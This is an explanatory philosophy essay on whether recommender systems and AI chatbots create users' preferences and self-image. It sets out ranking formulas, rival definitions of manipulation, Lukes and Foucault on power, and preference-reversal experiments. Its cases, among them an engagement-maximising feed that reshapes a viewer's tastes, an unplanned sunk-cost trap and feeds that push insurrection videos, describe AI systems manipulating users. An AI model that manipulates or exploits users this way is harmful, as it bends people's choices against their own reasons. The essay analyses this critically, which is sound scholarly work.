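# Can AI systems produce the preferences and self-understanding of their users?

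## Preferences, recommender systems and the claim about production

Recommender systems are programs that select and order the items people see on services such as YouTube, Spotify, TikTok and Amazon, usually by predicting how each person will respond. Chatbots built on language models now play a related role when people ask them what to read, what to cook or whether to leave a job. Critics of both technologies mostly accuse them of manipulation, meaning influence that is morally suspect because, depending on the account, it is hidden, exploits a weakness or disregards a person's reasons. That charge suggests that the person already wants something and the system steers them away from it. Some philosophers and computer scientists make the stronger claim that these systems help to form what people want and how they understand themselves.

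A listener has never heard bluegrass. Her music app adds one bluegrass track to an evening playlist, and she lets it play. A year later she has saved two hundred bluegrass songs, bought a festival ticket and started telling new colleagues that she is a bluegrass fan. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe a faster change, in which one weekend of YouTube recommendations turns a casual listener into an obsessed fan. Did the app find a taste she already had, change one, or create a new one?

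Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that when a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. A user's listening history would look much the same in all three cases. Going further requires a definition of preference.

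### What a preference is

Someone prefers X to Y when she ranks X above Y. The ranking is her own, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations". A desire has a single object, so she can want to hear a song without comparing it to anything. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note this contrast but stretch "preference" to cover any mental process that brings about liking or disliking, including automatic ones. That makes the claim about production too easy to prove, since even a catchy chorus produces a brief liking. The interesting cases involve lasting rankings and values, which are lasting commitments by which a person judges many particular options, such as a loyalty to live music over studio polish. Kanwal and Tran picture wants of the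 moment, practical goals, identity and values as layers that coexist in one person and can point in different directions.

Some preferences rest on others. A shopper prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and if she stops believing it she may well drop the toothpaste, while her preference for healthy teeth has not moved at all. The toothpaste preference is derived; a preference for something wanted for itself is basic. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a simple model of how derived preferences change, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Let u be the value a person gives to each complete way the world might be, and let U(X) be the average of u over all the ways in which X is true, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. When she comes to accept some proposition A, her new evaluation is

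U_A(X) = U(A and X).

Her probabilities have changed while u has stayed the same. If the listener always loved fast acoustic playing and close vocal harmony, and the app merely let her learn that bluegrass has both, then Jeffrey's formula describes her whole year. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much apparent taste change, including addiction and fashion, results from changes in information, prices and income while preferences stay stable. The encyclopedia's entry expresses doubt that belief-driven models can cover every case. That doubt seems justified, since people who look back on their favourite childhood activities rarely report that they were misinformed about them. Still, a system that has only supplied facts has done what a good reference book does, so the claim about production is most striking where it concerns basic preferences.

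People also have desires about their own desires, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires. His standard example is an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Ashton and Franklin describe cases where the two levels conflict. Someone who likes a film but dislikes liking it has a guilty pleasure, and someone who dislikes exercise and dislikes that about himself has what they call a guilty hatred. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out, so a cook who changed that preference would be doing him a favour.

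Economists often infer a person's preferences from her choices. In the simplest version, if she picks X from a set of options that also contains Y, X counts as at least as good as Y for her, and the resulting ranking is her revealed preference. Her stated preference is what she reports when asked. Asking has familiar problems. Franklin and colleagues mention that people may not answer honestly and that the wording of a question can influence the answer.

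A more serious problem with inferring preferences from behaviour is that choices also reflect other motives, such as politeness. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made this point in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells his example of a guest who likes apples but may leave the last one on the table out of politeness because other people are present. If there is also an orange, the apple is no longer the last piece of fruit, and she takes it. An observer who infers her preferences only from her choices must conclude that she prefers no apple to an apple and also an apple to no apple. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), from Understanding Society, quotes Sen's conclusion that evidence about such motives must come partly from "introspection and discussion".

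In a related formal result from 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann showed, as Franklin and colleagues report, that an observer cannot work out both how rational an agent is and what it prefers from its behaviour alone, without adding normative assumptions. For example, a chess player who loses may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose.

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, applies Sen's point to social media. Suppose someone scrolling through videos stops at one for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more, or she may have found it eye-catching while thinking the whole genre a waste of time. She may have hate-watched it, or her husband may have started talking to her and she never saw it. The platform records twelve seconds in every case. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) describes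 the gap as one between engagement and considered preferences, which are what people would choose with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Many users deplore the angry tone of online debate but keep engaging with content that provokes outrage.

Writers usually use the argument that behavior alone cannot show what a person prefers against platforms, but it applies equally to the platforms' critics. If watching a video for twelve seconds cannot show that a person wanted it, then playing bluegrass a thousand times cannot, on its own, show that an app gave someone a new preference.

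### How a recommender chooses

Platforms keep most details secret, but the general design is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalistic investigations and leaked documents. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the same four stages.

The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules or flag them so that a later stage can push them down. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool, which can contain billions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. Because the pool is so large, this stage has to use little computation per item, and it often relies on a small, rough copy of the ranking model. The ranking stage gives each candidate a score and sorts by it. Re-ranking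 then adjusts the order to improve the list as a whole, for instance by separating several posts from one account so that the user does not get bored, and the platform shows her the top of the list.

Most of the interest lies in the score. For each item the system predicts how likely this user is to like it, comment on it or share it, and how long she will look at it. These responses are what the industry calls engagement. The score is a weighted sum of the predictions, with penalties for items that look fraudulent or low in quality. Brown reproduces the simplified version that Thorburn and colleagues use as an illustration:

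Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Here Pr(like) is the predicted probability of a like, and so on. Suppose the system is choosing between a video in a style the listener already follows and a bluegrass clip, with no penalties on either (the numbers are invented). For the familiar video it predicts a 30% chance of a like, 2% of a comment, 1% of a share and half a minute of viewing, which gives 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.46. For the bluegrass clip it predicts 10%, 5%, 4% and 0.8 of a minute, which gives 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.40 + 3.20 = 3.85. The system ranks the clip first, although she is a third as likely to click "like" on it. The sum does not include whether she will be glad she watched or what she will want next month.

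The weights are business decisions. Thorburn and colleagues write that YouTube has leaned towards watch time and TikTok towards retention and time in the app, but they stress that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Twitter was the first major social network to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* That formula also multiplied probabilities by weights and added up the results. The company, now called X, released newer code in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes a system whose architecture comes from the language model Grok-1. It still ranks posts by predicted engagement but no longer relies on features that engineers picked by hand.

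Engineers train the predictive models on past engagement by this user and by others who resemble her. When the listener lets the banjo track finish, the predicted score of similar tracks rises, so more of them reach her playlist and she has more chances to finish one. This kind of loop can gradually identify an existing taste or build up a new one, and the calculations are the same in both cases.

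Unlike a recommender, a language model assistant answers in words, so it can give reasons, compare options and describe the user to herself ("you seem to like music with a story in it"). A recommender also classifies its users, but they mostly have to guess how from what appears in their feed. The assistant adapts within a conversation to what the user has just said, and some versions store facts about her for later conversations. She can also tell it what she wants and why, which gives it some of the discussion that Sen thought an observer needed. It may still be unclear whether her answers report a preference or form one on the spot.

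### Two readings of the claim

"The app produced her preference" can mean two things. On the causal reading, the app caused her to form a lasting preference that she would not otherwise have had. On the constitutive reading, there was no fact beforehand about whether she preferred bluegrass, and her use of the app helped settle whether she did. Both readings also apply to self-understanding, which is how a person interprets who she is and what she wants, and what she believes about them.

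| | Causal reading | Constitutive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Without the app she would not have come to prefer bluegrass. | Nothing about her settled whether she preferred bluegrass until a year of listening helped to settle it. |
| Self-understanding | Without the app she would not have come to think of herself as a fan. | Nothing settled whether she was "a bluegrass person", and taking up the description helped to make her one. |

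Either reading can be true without the other. If she had firmly disliked banjos and the app gradually overcame that dislike, it caused a new preference but filled no gap. If the question was open, but a concert with a friend the following month would have settled it the same way, the app helped to constitute a preference she would have had anyway. The causal reading also depends on what the app is compared with, and the answer may differ if the alternative is a year of silence, a year of radio, or a year of randomly chosen tracks.

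The logic of preference allows for the constitutive reading. A person's preference ranking often has gaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts by how they can be filled. Some can be filled in only one way, which the person can discover by observation or introspection. Others can be filled in several ways, and it is "genuinely undetermined" how the ranking will come out. A third kind may never be filled, such as whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. An app reveals a preference if it fills a gap that could be filled in only one way, but it helps make the preference if several ways were possible.

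*The Intercepted Self* (2025) goes much further. It treats the self as an ongoing process of exchange with other people, surroundings and technologies, and holds that preferences arise through that process rather than being built into the self. This may be true, but it is too general to be useful alone. If every preference arises this way, so did the listener's taste for her grandmother's soup, and the theory gives no reason to single out AI. The more modest version requires only that some gaps are of the open kind and that some AI systems help to close them.

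### The argument

The case for production, put as plainly as possible, has four premises:

1. Some preferences are not settled before a person meets the options or has to choose.
2. AI systems influence how such preferences get settled.
3. Some of that influence is not manipulation.
4. People's descriptions of themselves help to fix what they want, and AI systems supply such descriptions.

If all four hold, AI systems help produce some of their users' preferences and self-understanding, and critics who look only for manipulation will miss part of what these systems do.

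One premise can be false while others are true. Someone who thinks that AI mostly reveals existing tastes denies the first, and if she is right, the constitutive reading fails for preferences. The causal reading could still hold, because a system might overturn a preference that was already settled. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a research agenda for the design of these systems, accepts the first two premises almost in passing: users often know too little about the available items to have fully formed preferences, and interaction with the recommender "helps shape" them. These assumptions are reasonable for an engineer to build on, but they are not measurements, and the second premise could be true but unimportant if the effects are tiny.

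The third premise depends on what manipulation is, and accounts differ. Ashton and Franklin, for example, deny that it has to be hidden, which widens the category. The fourth premise has two halves that need separate support. Brown illustrates the first half with a disengaged lawyer whose wish to be a painter takes shape only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. She reflects on the question and comes to endorse a desire that, according to Brown, the conversation helped to construct. A chatbot can ask the same question, but we would need evidence to know whether people take such questions as seriously from software as from a colleague.

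One common objection disputes none of the four premises but holds that an app that forms people's wants is nothing special, because parents, friends, schools and radio stations have always formed them. The scoring formula suggests part of a reply. A grandmother who plays the banjo may well produce a bluegrass fan, but she does not choose each tune by a weighted forecast of the child's reactions, with weights that a company has set for its own purposes. The app's influence does work differently, though this does not yet show that anything is wrong with it. The argument's conclusion is not a complaint. A recommender that taught the reluctant mushroom eater to enjoy mushrooms would have produced a preference that, by his own account, he would be pleased to have. Whether that preference would be authentic, in the sense of being defensibly his own, is a separate question from how he came by it.

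## What manipulation is and which influences fall outside it

The argument's third premise is that some of AI systems' influence on preferences is not manipulation. This is trivially true under a narrow definition of manipulation and false under a broad enough one. Three invented cases help distinguish the definitions.

In the case of the fake fan, a ticket seller uses a woman's late-night listening to work out when she is likely to feel lonely. At those hours, it shows her a festival advert that looks like a message from another fan who has nobody to go with. She buys a ticket before she thinks to ask who wrote the advert.

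A recommender can change what a user likes without any scheming. Suppose an engineer trains a video app's recommender to maximise viewing time. One user joined for the recipes, but he spends longer watching clips of chefs insulting each other, so the system shows him more of those. He often means to watch one and watches ten. Six months later he looks forward to those clips and finds recipes dull. Nobody at the company wanted this or knows about it.

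Suppose a listener's music app labels each suggested song as chosen by software, shows which of her earlier plays led to it, and lets her turn suggestions off. She leaves them on and comes to love bluegrass.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) explains why it is hard to define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, which is how many people first think of it. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example of such influence if it worked as well as people imagine. Taken literally, the definition excludes most of what people call manipulation, since someone who guilt-trips a friend still leaves her deliberating. If it covers any non-rational influence, it includes too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Some newer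 versions are based on damage to reasoning instead. Massimo Renzo, for instance, holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason.

The broad version, which counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, fits tastes badly. A person comes to love bluegrass by hearing it, not by being argued into it. By that definition, the labelled playlist would manipulate her, and so would any friend who played her a record.

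On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or misplaced attention. Robert Noggle wrote in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Iago, who makes Othello jealous with planted evidence, fits this account, and so does the fake fan. The feud feed does not, because nobody is making such an attempt. Nagging is hard to explain on this account, because a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times is tricking no one, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative.

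Nagging is easier to explain as pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms. The doctor has neither persuaded nor forced him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers who explain manipulation as pressure claim only that such pressure is enough for manipulation, and allow that manipulation takes other forms. They have to allow this because the fake fan doesn't threaten the lonely woman with anything. Other philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. That covers more cases but doesn't explain why one word should apply to two such different things.

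### Hidden influence and indifference

The most influential definition in debates about technology comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting her decision-making vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Methods of manipulation include deception, playing on emotions and using cognitive biases, the unreliable shortcuts people take when they decide.

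Susser and colleagues use examples from advertising to show where they draw the line. A banner with a doctor's contact details on a health website is not manipulative, because visitors are looking for that sort of thing and can see what it is. The advert would be manipulative if the doctor were a psychiatrist and the advertiser targeted people it suspected of being depressed, at the hours when they probably felt worst. Susser and colleagues also suspect that openly tempting or guilt-tripping a friend is usually a failed attempt at manipulation, since a person who knows that someone is trying to influence her can take that into account.

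This is the weakest part of the account. An estate agent may bake biscuits before a viewing to make a house smell like home, and buyers may be swayed even though they know exactly what she is doing. The definition also invites the response that people should simply learn to spot manipulation, which puts the burden on its victims.

A label may also not be enough to rule out covert influence. Susser and colleagues point out that people stop noticing technology once they are used to it. The bluegrass listener may read the note under her first suggested song but ignore the one under her three-hundredth. They add that notice alone does not neutralise manipulation, because a person would need to know who is influencing her, how and why. The labelled playlist comes closer to that standard than a "recommended for you" tag does, but to meet it fully, the company would also have to tell the listener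 that it picks songs to keep her subscribed.

In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), the philosopher of technology Michael Klenk argues that people manipulate when they try to influence someone toward a goal and their choice of method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to that person. He borrows an example from Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she has calculated that arguments will win the election. She would have used slogans if they had tested better. Klenk thinks she manipulates her voters even though every argument is good.

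Klenk's view clearly counts the fake fan and the feud feed as manipulative. His own example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects whatever holds attention, regardless of whether a video gives the viewer any reason to watch it. The labelled playlist is harder to classify. The notes are honest, but they explain a choice that the software made by predicting how long she would listen. If that prediction fully explains the choice, the app is manipulative under Klenk's definition even with the label, but it is not if the company designed it to show her music she would find worth hearing. With music, though, it is unclear what counts as revealing a reason, since playing her the song may be the best way to show her what there is to like. Klenk admits that the ideal needs more detail and that his view risks counting too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

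### Can a machine manipulate without intending to?

Several of these definitions require an intention, and a recommender has none in the ordinary sense. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and colleagues (2024), in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, show why we cannot always say that the people who built it are the manipulators instead. They imagine an engineer at Instagram who trains an algorithm to suggest videos and adverts that will interest users, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing all sorts of Americans far-right videos that urge insurrection, next to adverts for guns. Some viewers sympathise, while others are repelled but cannot stop watching. These viewers seem to have been manipulated, though not by the engineer, who expected none of this.

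A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention covers too many cases. Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger at dinner who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and his desire to get drunk returns. The stranger's face has affected his desires without going through his reasoning, but the stranger has not manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add a condition. They call behaviour manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if that tendency is part of the reason the behaviour exists. The algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. Daniel's case doesn't meet the condition, because the stranger's effect on him doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way.

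By this standard, the feud feed manipulates the man into watching, since the system shows him feuds because they keep him watching. It may not, strictly speaking, have manipulated his taste. His new taste for feuds is a by-product that doesn't explain the system's behaviour, unless the taste itself raises his viewing time and training comes to favour it.

An account of manipulation can still keep some role for human minds. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related option for software, calling an algorithm manipulative when its designers took too little care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This approach seems right for the feud feed, since the engineer wanted longer viewing and never checked what was producing it. It also identifies someone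 who can be held responsible. Pepp and colleagues name the algorithm as the manipulator, but their view is similar in practice because they put the duty of precaution on the company that releases it.

Optimisation can also produce a recognisable trick that nobody designed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) gives the example of a recommender that steers users into a long video series because people who have already watched several hours feel they should finish (the sunk cost fallacy). A salesman who planned the same thing would be exploiting that weakness on purpose.

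The table applies each account to the three cases.

| Account | Needs an intention? | Fake fan | Feud feed | Labelled playlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or damaging reason | Renzo's version does; simpler ones do not | Yes | Yes, if no intention is needed | No, unless all non-rational influence counts |
| Trickery (Noggle's 1996 version) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pressure | Usually | No | No | No |
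| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference to reasons | No, a function is enough | Yes | Yes | Depends on why the app picks the songs |
| Bypassing that explains the behaviour | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The premise holds on most of these accounts, but it is weaker in practice because commercial recommenders rank largely by predicted engagement and seldom give users explanations as full as the labelled playlist's. On Klenk's view, we should expect production without manipulation to be possible but fairly rare.

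### Manipulating someone into a new desire

An obvious objection to contrasting manipulation with the production of preferences is that manipulation never required fixed preferences. Othello did not want Desdemona dead when the play began, and Iago manipulated him into wanting it. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals", and Noggle's definition explicitly mentions desires. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man assailed by demons that gave him a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for orange squash. Robert Goodin's 1980 test does presuppose existing wants, because it depends on whether an influence was deceptive and whether it went against the presumed will of the person subject to it. But that is one test among many, and the objection succeeds against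 anyone who defines manipulation as interference with existing wants.

Manipulation and production are different ideas. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk borrows the philosopher Ian Hacking's observation that words ending in "-ion" can refer either to a process or to its result. Most definitions of manipulation concern the process, how one party influences another. Production, on its causal reading, concerns the result, a new and lasting preference. An influence can therefore be one without the other. The fake fan manipulates a woman who already liked festivals and wanted company, and she buys a ticket without acquiring a new taste. The labelled playlist gives the listener a new taste but, on most accounts, does not manipulate her. The feud feed does both if machines can manipulate without intending to, while a doctor's banner on a health website usually does neither.

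Klenk argues that manipulation can also be a kind of result. On his account, behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, whatever the source of the injustice. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago got him to hold it. Some cases, such as flirting, look harmless, and Klenk replies that the injustice in them may be trivial. This reply protects the theory but risks finding an injustice wherever one is needed. Even so, on his account a "manipulated" taste is one with a certain history, so two people could love bluegrass equally while only one has a complaint about how they came to love it.

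Separating these ideas also helps when preferences were unsettled to begin with. Pepp and colleagues compare what viewers watched with what they would rationally have chosen. For the man with the feud feed, part of that comparison is easy, because he meant to watch one clip and watched ten. It is harder to say whether he would rationally have chosen to become someone who enjoys feuds, and there may be no answer if nothing about him settled the matter beforehand. Definitions based only on the influencer's methods avoid this difficulty, since a company can hide what it is doing, or not care about reasons, whatever the user wanted.

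In *Pulling Our Strings*, Poljanšek divides AI's influence along a similar line. He starts from what he calls a person's background, the habits and associations that shape how things strike her before she thinks about them. For many people, a beach immediately brings to mind palm trees, cocktails and holidays. Background hijacking uses associations that already exist. He cites the whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams, who says Facebook tracked when teenage girls deleted selfies so that a beauty company could show them an advert at that moment. Background entrapment slowly changes the associations themselves, for example by leading someone from mainstream doubts to steadily more radical material until the world feels different to her. Poljanšek argues that debates about AI and manipulation have mostly dealt with hijacking and have overlooked entrapment.

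He compares this with what a DJ does. A good DJ reads the room and picks the record that will work now, but over time also teaches the audience to hear rhythms they could not previously follow. People choose to be influenced by a DJ, whereas AI applications, he says, work on them without their notice or consent, so he calls both hijacking and entrapment manipulation. The comparison supports the reply more than it supports his use of the word "manipulation", because the DJ and the app may retrain a listener's ear in exactly the same way and differ in whether she knew and agreed. His evidence for entrapment is also thin. He cites signs that platforms are starting to optimise for long-term measures, which shows a possible motive for resetting people's associations but not that this has happened.

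### Lukes and Foucault on power

The stronger claim about AI has roots in older theories of power. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that his predecessors took too narrow a view of power. Robert Dahl had studied who gets their way when people openly disagree, and Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had added the power to keep a question off the agenda. Lukes added a third dimension, the power to shape what people want so that no disagreement arises. He asked whether it is not "the supreme exercise of power" to give others the desires one wants them to have (quoted in *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4*, on the blog Social Theory Applied, 2013).

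One of Lukes's examples is Gary, Indiana, a town that US Steel built. Air pollution stayed off the political agenda there for years, although the company hardly had to argue against controls. Lukes argued that the company had power over the residents even if they were not demanding clean air, because people would rather not be poisoned and so had a real interest in it. He defined power over someone as affecting her against her interests, and he tied those interests to what she would want if she could choose free of that power.

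*Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013) reports a main criticism of this account, that it defines interests by hypothetical desires. Someone, usually the critic, has to decide what people would want in circumstances that do not exist. This is not much of a problem with poisoned air, but it is a serious one with feuding chefs, since the critic's judgment may reflect only a personal preference for recipes.

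Lukes's framework also needs to account for companies that are unaware of their effects on users. Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, separates those who dominate knowingly from those who do so without realising it, and says the difference matters morally. A company that runs the feud feed without knowing its effects is in a different moral position from one that has read an internal study of them and changed nothing.

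The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault argued that power is productive, meaning that it forms a person's abilities, habits and ideas about who he is. He rejected the idea that power mainly represses or distorts something that was there before. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975) he described how armies, schools, hospitals and prisons began to train people through timetables, drills, inspection and written records. A school examination, for example, compares each pupil with a norm, ranks him and adds the result to his file. Teachers then treat him as gifted or slow, and he learns to see himself that way and to correct himself by the same standard. Foucault called a person formed this way a "subject" because the word means both someone under another's control and someone with an identity of his own.

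Lukes and Foucault disagree about whether people have a true self with real interests. Lukes holds that people have real interests which their present wants may hide, so the man with the feud feed could be mistaken about his own good, and a critic could say so. Foucault's account has no such true self. He would ask how the app sorts viewers, what kind of viewer it turns the man into, and what he can still do about it. This avoids guessing at the man's real interests, but it makes it harder to say what is wrong. The philosopher Nancy Fraser raised this objection to Foucault in the early 1980s, asking why resisting is better than submitting if every self is a product of power.

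Lukes's approach fits the causal reading of production, and Foucault's fits the constitutive one. A defender of the argument can apply different readings to different preferences. For example, the man with the feud feed may have a real interest in sleep that the app works against, while nothing about him determined in advance whether he would enjoy watching chefs argue.

### Small effects on many people

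The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar think that critics of automated influence focus too much on individual users. Automated influence is their term for using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with messages or content intended to change their behaviour. They distinguish interactional criticism, which is about whether the system wronged a particular person, from structural criticism, which is about the effects on power, knowledge and resources across a society.

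They find the interactional complaint about manipulation real but usually modest. They count undermining someone's ability to choose among her options in ways that advance her goals as manipulation, even when it isn't hidden, because many biases work on people who know about them. But they judge that targeted advertising is not much more effective than other advertising, and that one purchase or one vote has low stakes for the person concerned. They make an exception for people whose whole picture of the world has changed because of what recommenders showed them.

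Their structural complaint is about what they call stochastic manipulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign shows adverts to ten million people and changes the vote of one in a thousand. Almost nobody who saw the adverts has much of a grievance, yet 10,000 votes have changed, which could decide a close election. Benn and Lazar's main worry is that a few people with the right tools gain this power over whole populations. Outsiders cannot tell how well the tools work, and citizens who suspect that they work trust each other's opinions less, even where the suspicion is false.

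The same arithmetic applies to tastes. A recommender that slightly changed what each of a hundred million listeners enjoyed could change which musicians earn a living without any listener noticing. But Benn and Lazar object mainly to who holds the power, and much less to changes in preferences. Democratic control of the feud feed would meet most of their complaint, even if the software stayed the same and the man kept losing his taste for recipes.

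## Whether preferences are fixed, discovered or constructed

The man with the feud feed may always have been disposed to enjoy watching chefs insult each other, or nothing about him may have determined whether he would enjoy it until the app had shown him several hundred clips. The argument's first premise is that some preferences are undetermined in this way before a person meets the options or has to choose.

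Economists and psychologists have three models of what happens when someone seems to develop a new taste. In the fixed model, tastes stay the same while prices, information and experience change. In the discovery model, people try things and learn what they would have liked all along. In the construction model, people often assemble a ranking when asked for one, rather than recalling one they already had.

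### Stable tastes and a trained ear

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) defended an especially strong form of the view that preferences are fixed. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody.

Music looks like an awkward case for them. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that people use records and concerts, along with time and skill, to produce the thing they actually want, which they called music appreciation. In symbols,

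M = M(t, S)

where t is the time a person spends on music and S is her musical skill, a kind of capital that grows with education and past listening. The more skill she has, the more each hour yields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of bluegrass at first gives the listener one unit of enjoyment, while an hour of pop gives her two. After a year she can follow the fiddle when it takes over from the banjo, and an hour of bluegrass gives her three. She switches, although she wants musical enjoyment exactly as much as she did before. Only its price in hours has fallen.

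Harmful addiction works the other way round. Heroin reduces a person's capacity for euphoria, so each dose produces less, and someone who still wants nearly as much euphoria takes more heroin. The feud feed might fit this pattern if the man now needs ten clips to get what one clip used to give him. Stigler and Becker also explain why the young take up new ways of life faster than the old. Older people have skills suited to the old ways and fewer years to benefit from learning new ones, so the two groups can behave differently even if their tastes are identical.

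Stigler and Becker treat advertising the same way. Suppose someone buys festival tickets to meet friendly people. The price she acts on is p/g, where p is the price of a ticket and g is the number of friendly people she expects to meet per ticket. If an advert convinces her that she will meet twice as many as she had expected, p/g halves, even though the ticket still costs $60. Stigler and Becker count this as a price change whether or not the advert is accurate.

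Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. That is a reasonable research strategy, since an economist who explains every odd purchase by a change of taste has explained very little. But the theory does little to weaken the first premise, because the tastes it holds stable are very deep ones, such as those for musical enjoyment and company, and everything above that level can change. An app that influenced which skills the listener's ear acquired would also have influenced what she plays in the evening. Most people would say the app taught her to like bluegrass, though Stigler and Becker would call it an investment in capital.

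### Rankings assembled on request

The construction model grew out of experiments in which people gave conflicting answers to what was logically the same question. In one, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered pairs of bets to people at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using chips worth 25 cents. Slovic (1995) describes a typical pair in *The Construction of Preference*. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average.

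Each person chose between a safer bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. People chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still asked more for the long shot. Some people stuck to this pattern so firmly that an experimenter could take their money repeatedly by trading bets with them, without anyone playing a bet.

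If these people had a stored ranking of the two bets, both questions should have produced the same ranking. Slovic's explanation is that the question affects what people attend to. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win, 79 chips, and adjusts roughly downwards, while someone choosing focuses more on the odds. When researchers replaced the money with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, so that prices and prizes were no longer both in dollars, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

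The effect also occurs outside gambling. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, yet 75% of the time they put a higher cash value on the later one.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the experiments that had found preference reversals, including that people behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They then ran experiments designed to remove these flaws, but the reversals remained. The reversals disappeared in later market experiments, where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency.

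Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches. Simon (2008) repeats a similar comparison, that preferences are more like something an architect builds than something an archaeologist digs up, and notes that people also change their preferences while deciding.

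In a later experiment, reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products. Each student had to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and say whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might commit them to a real purchase. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball.

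Ariely and colleagues think the students had only a rough range of prices in mind and based their later answers on their first one. A student who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine has to value a better one at more than $25 to be consistent. Her answers may be consistent enough for an economist to draw a demand curve from them, even though the first was influenced by the digits of her Social Security number.

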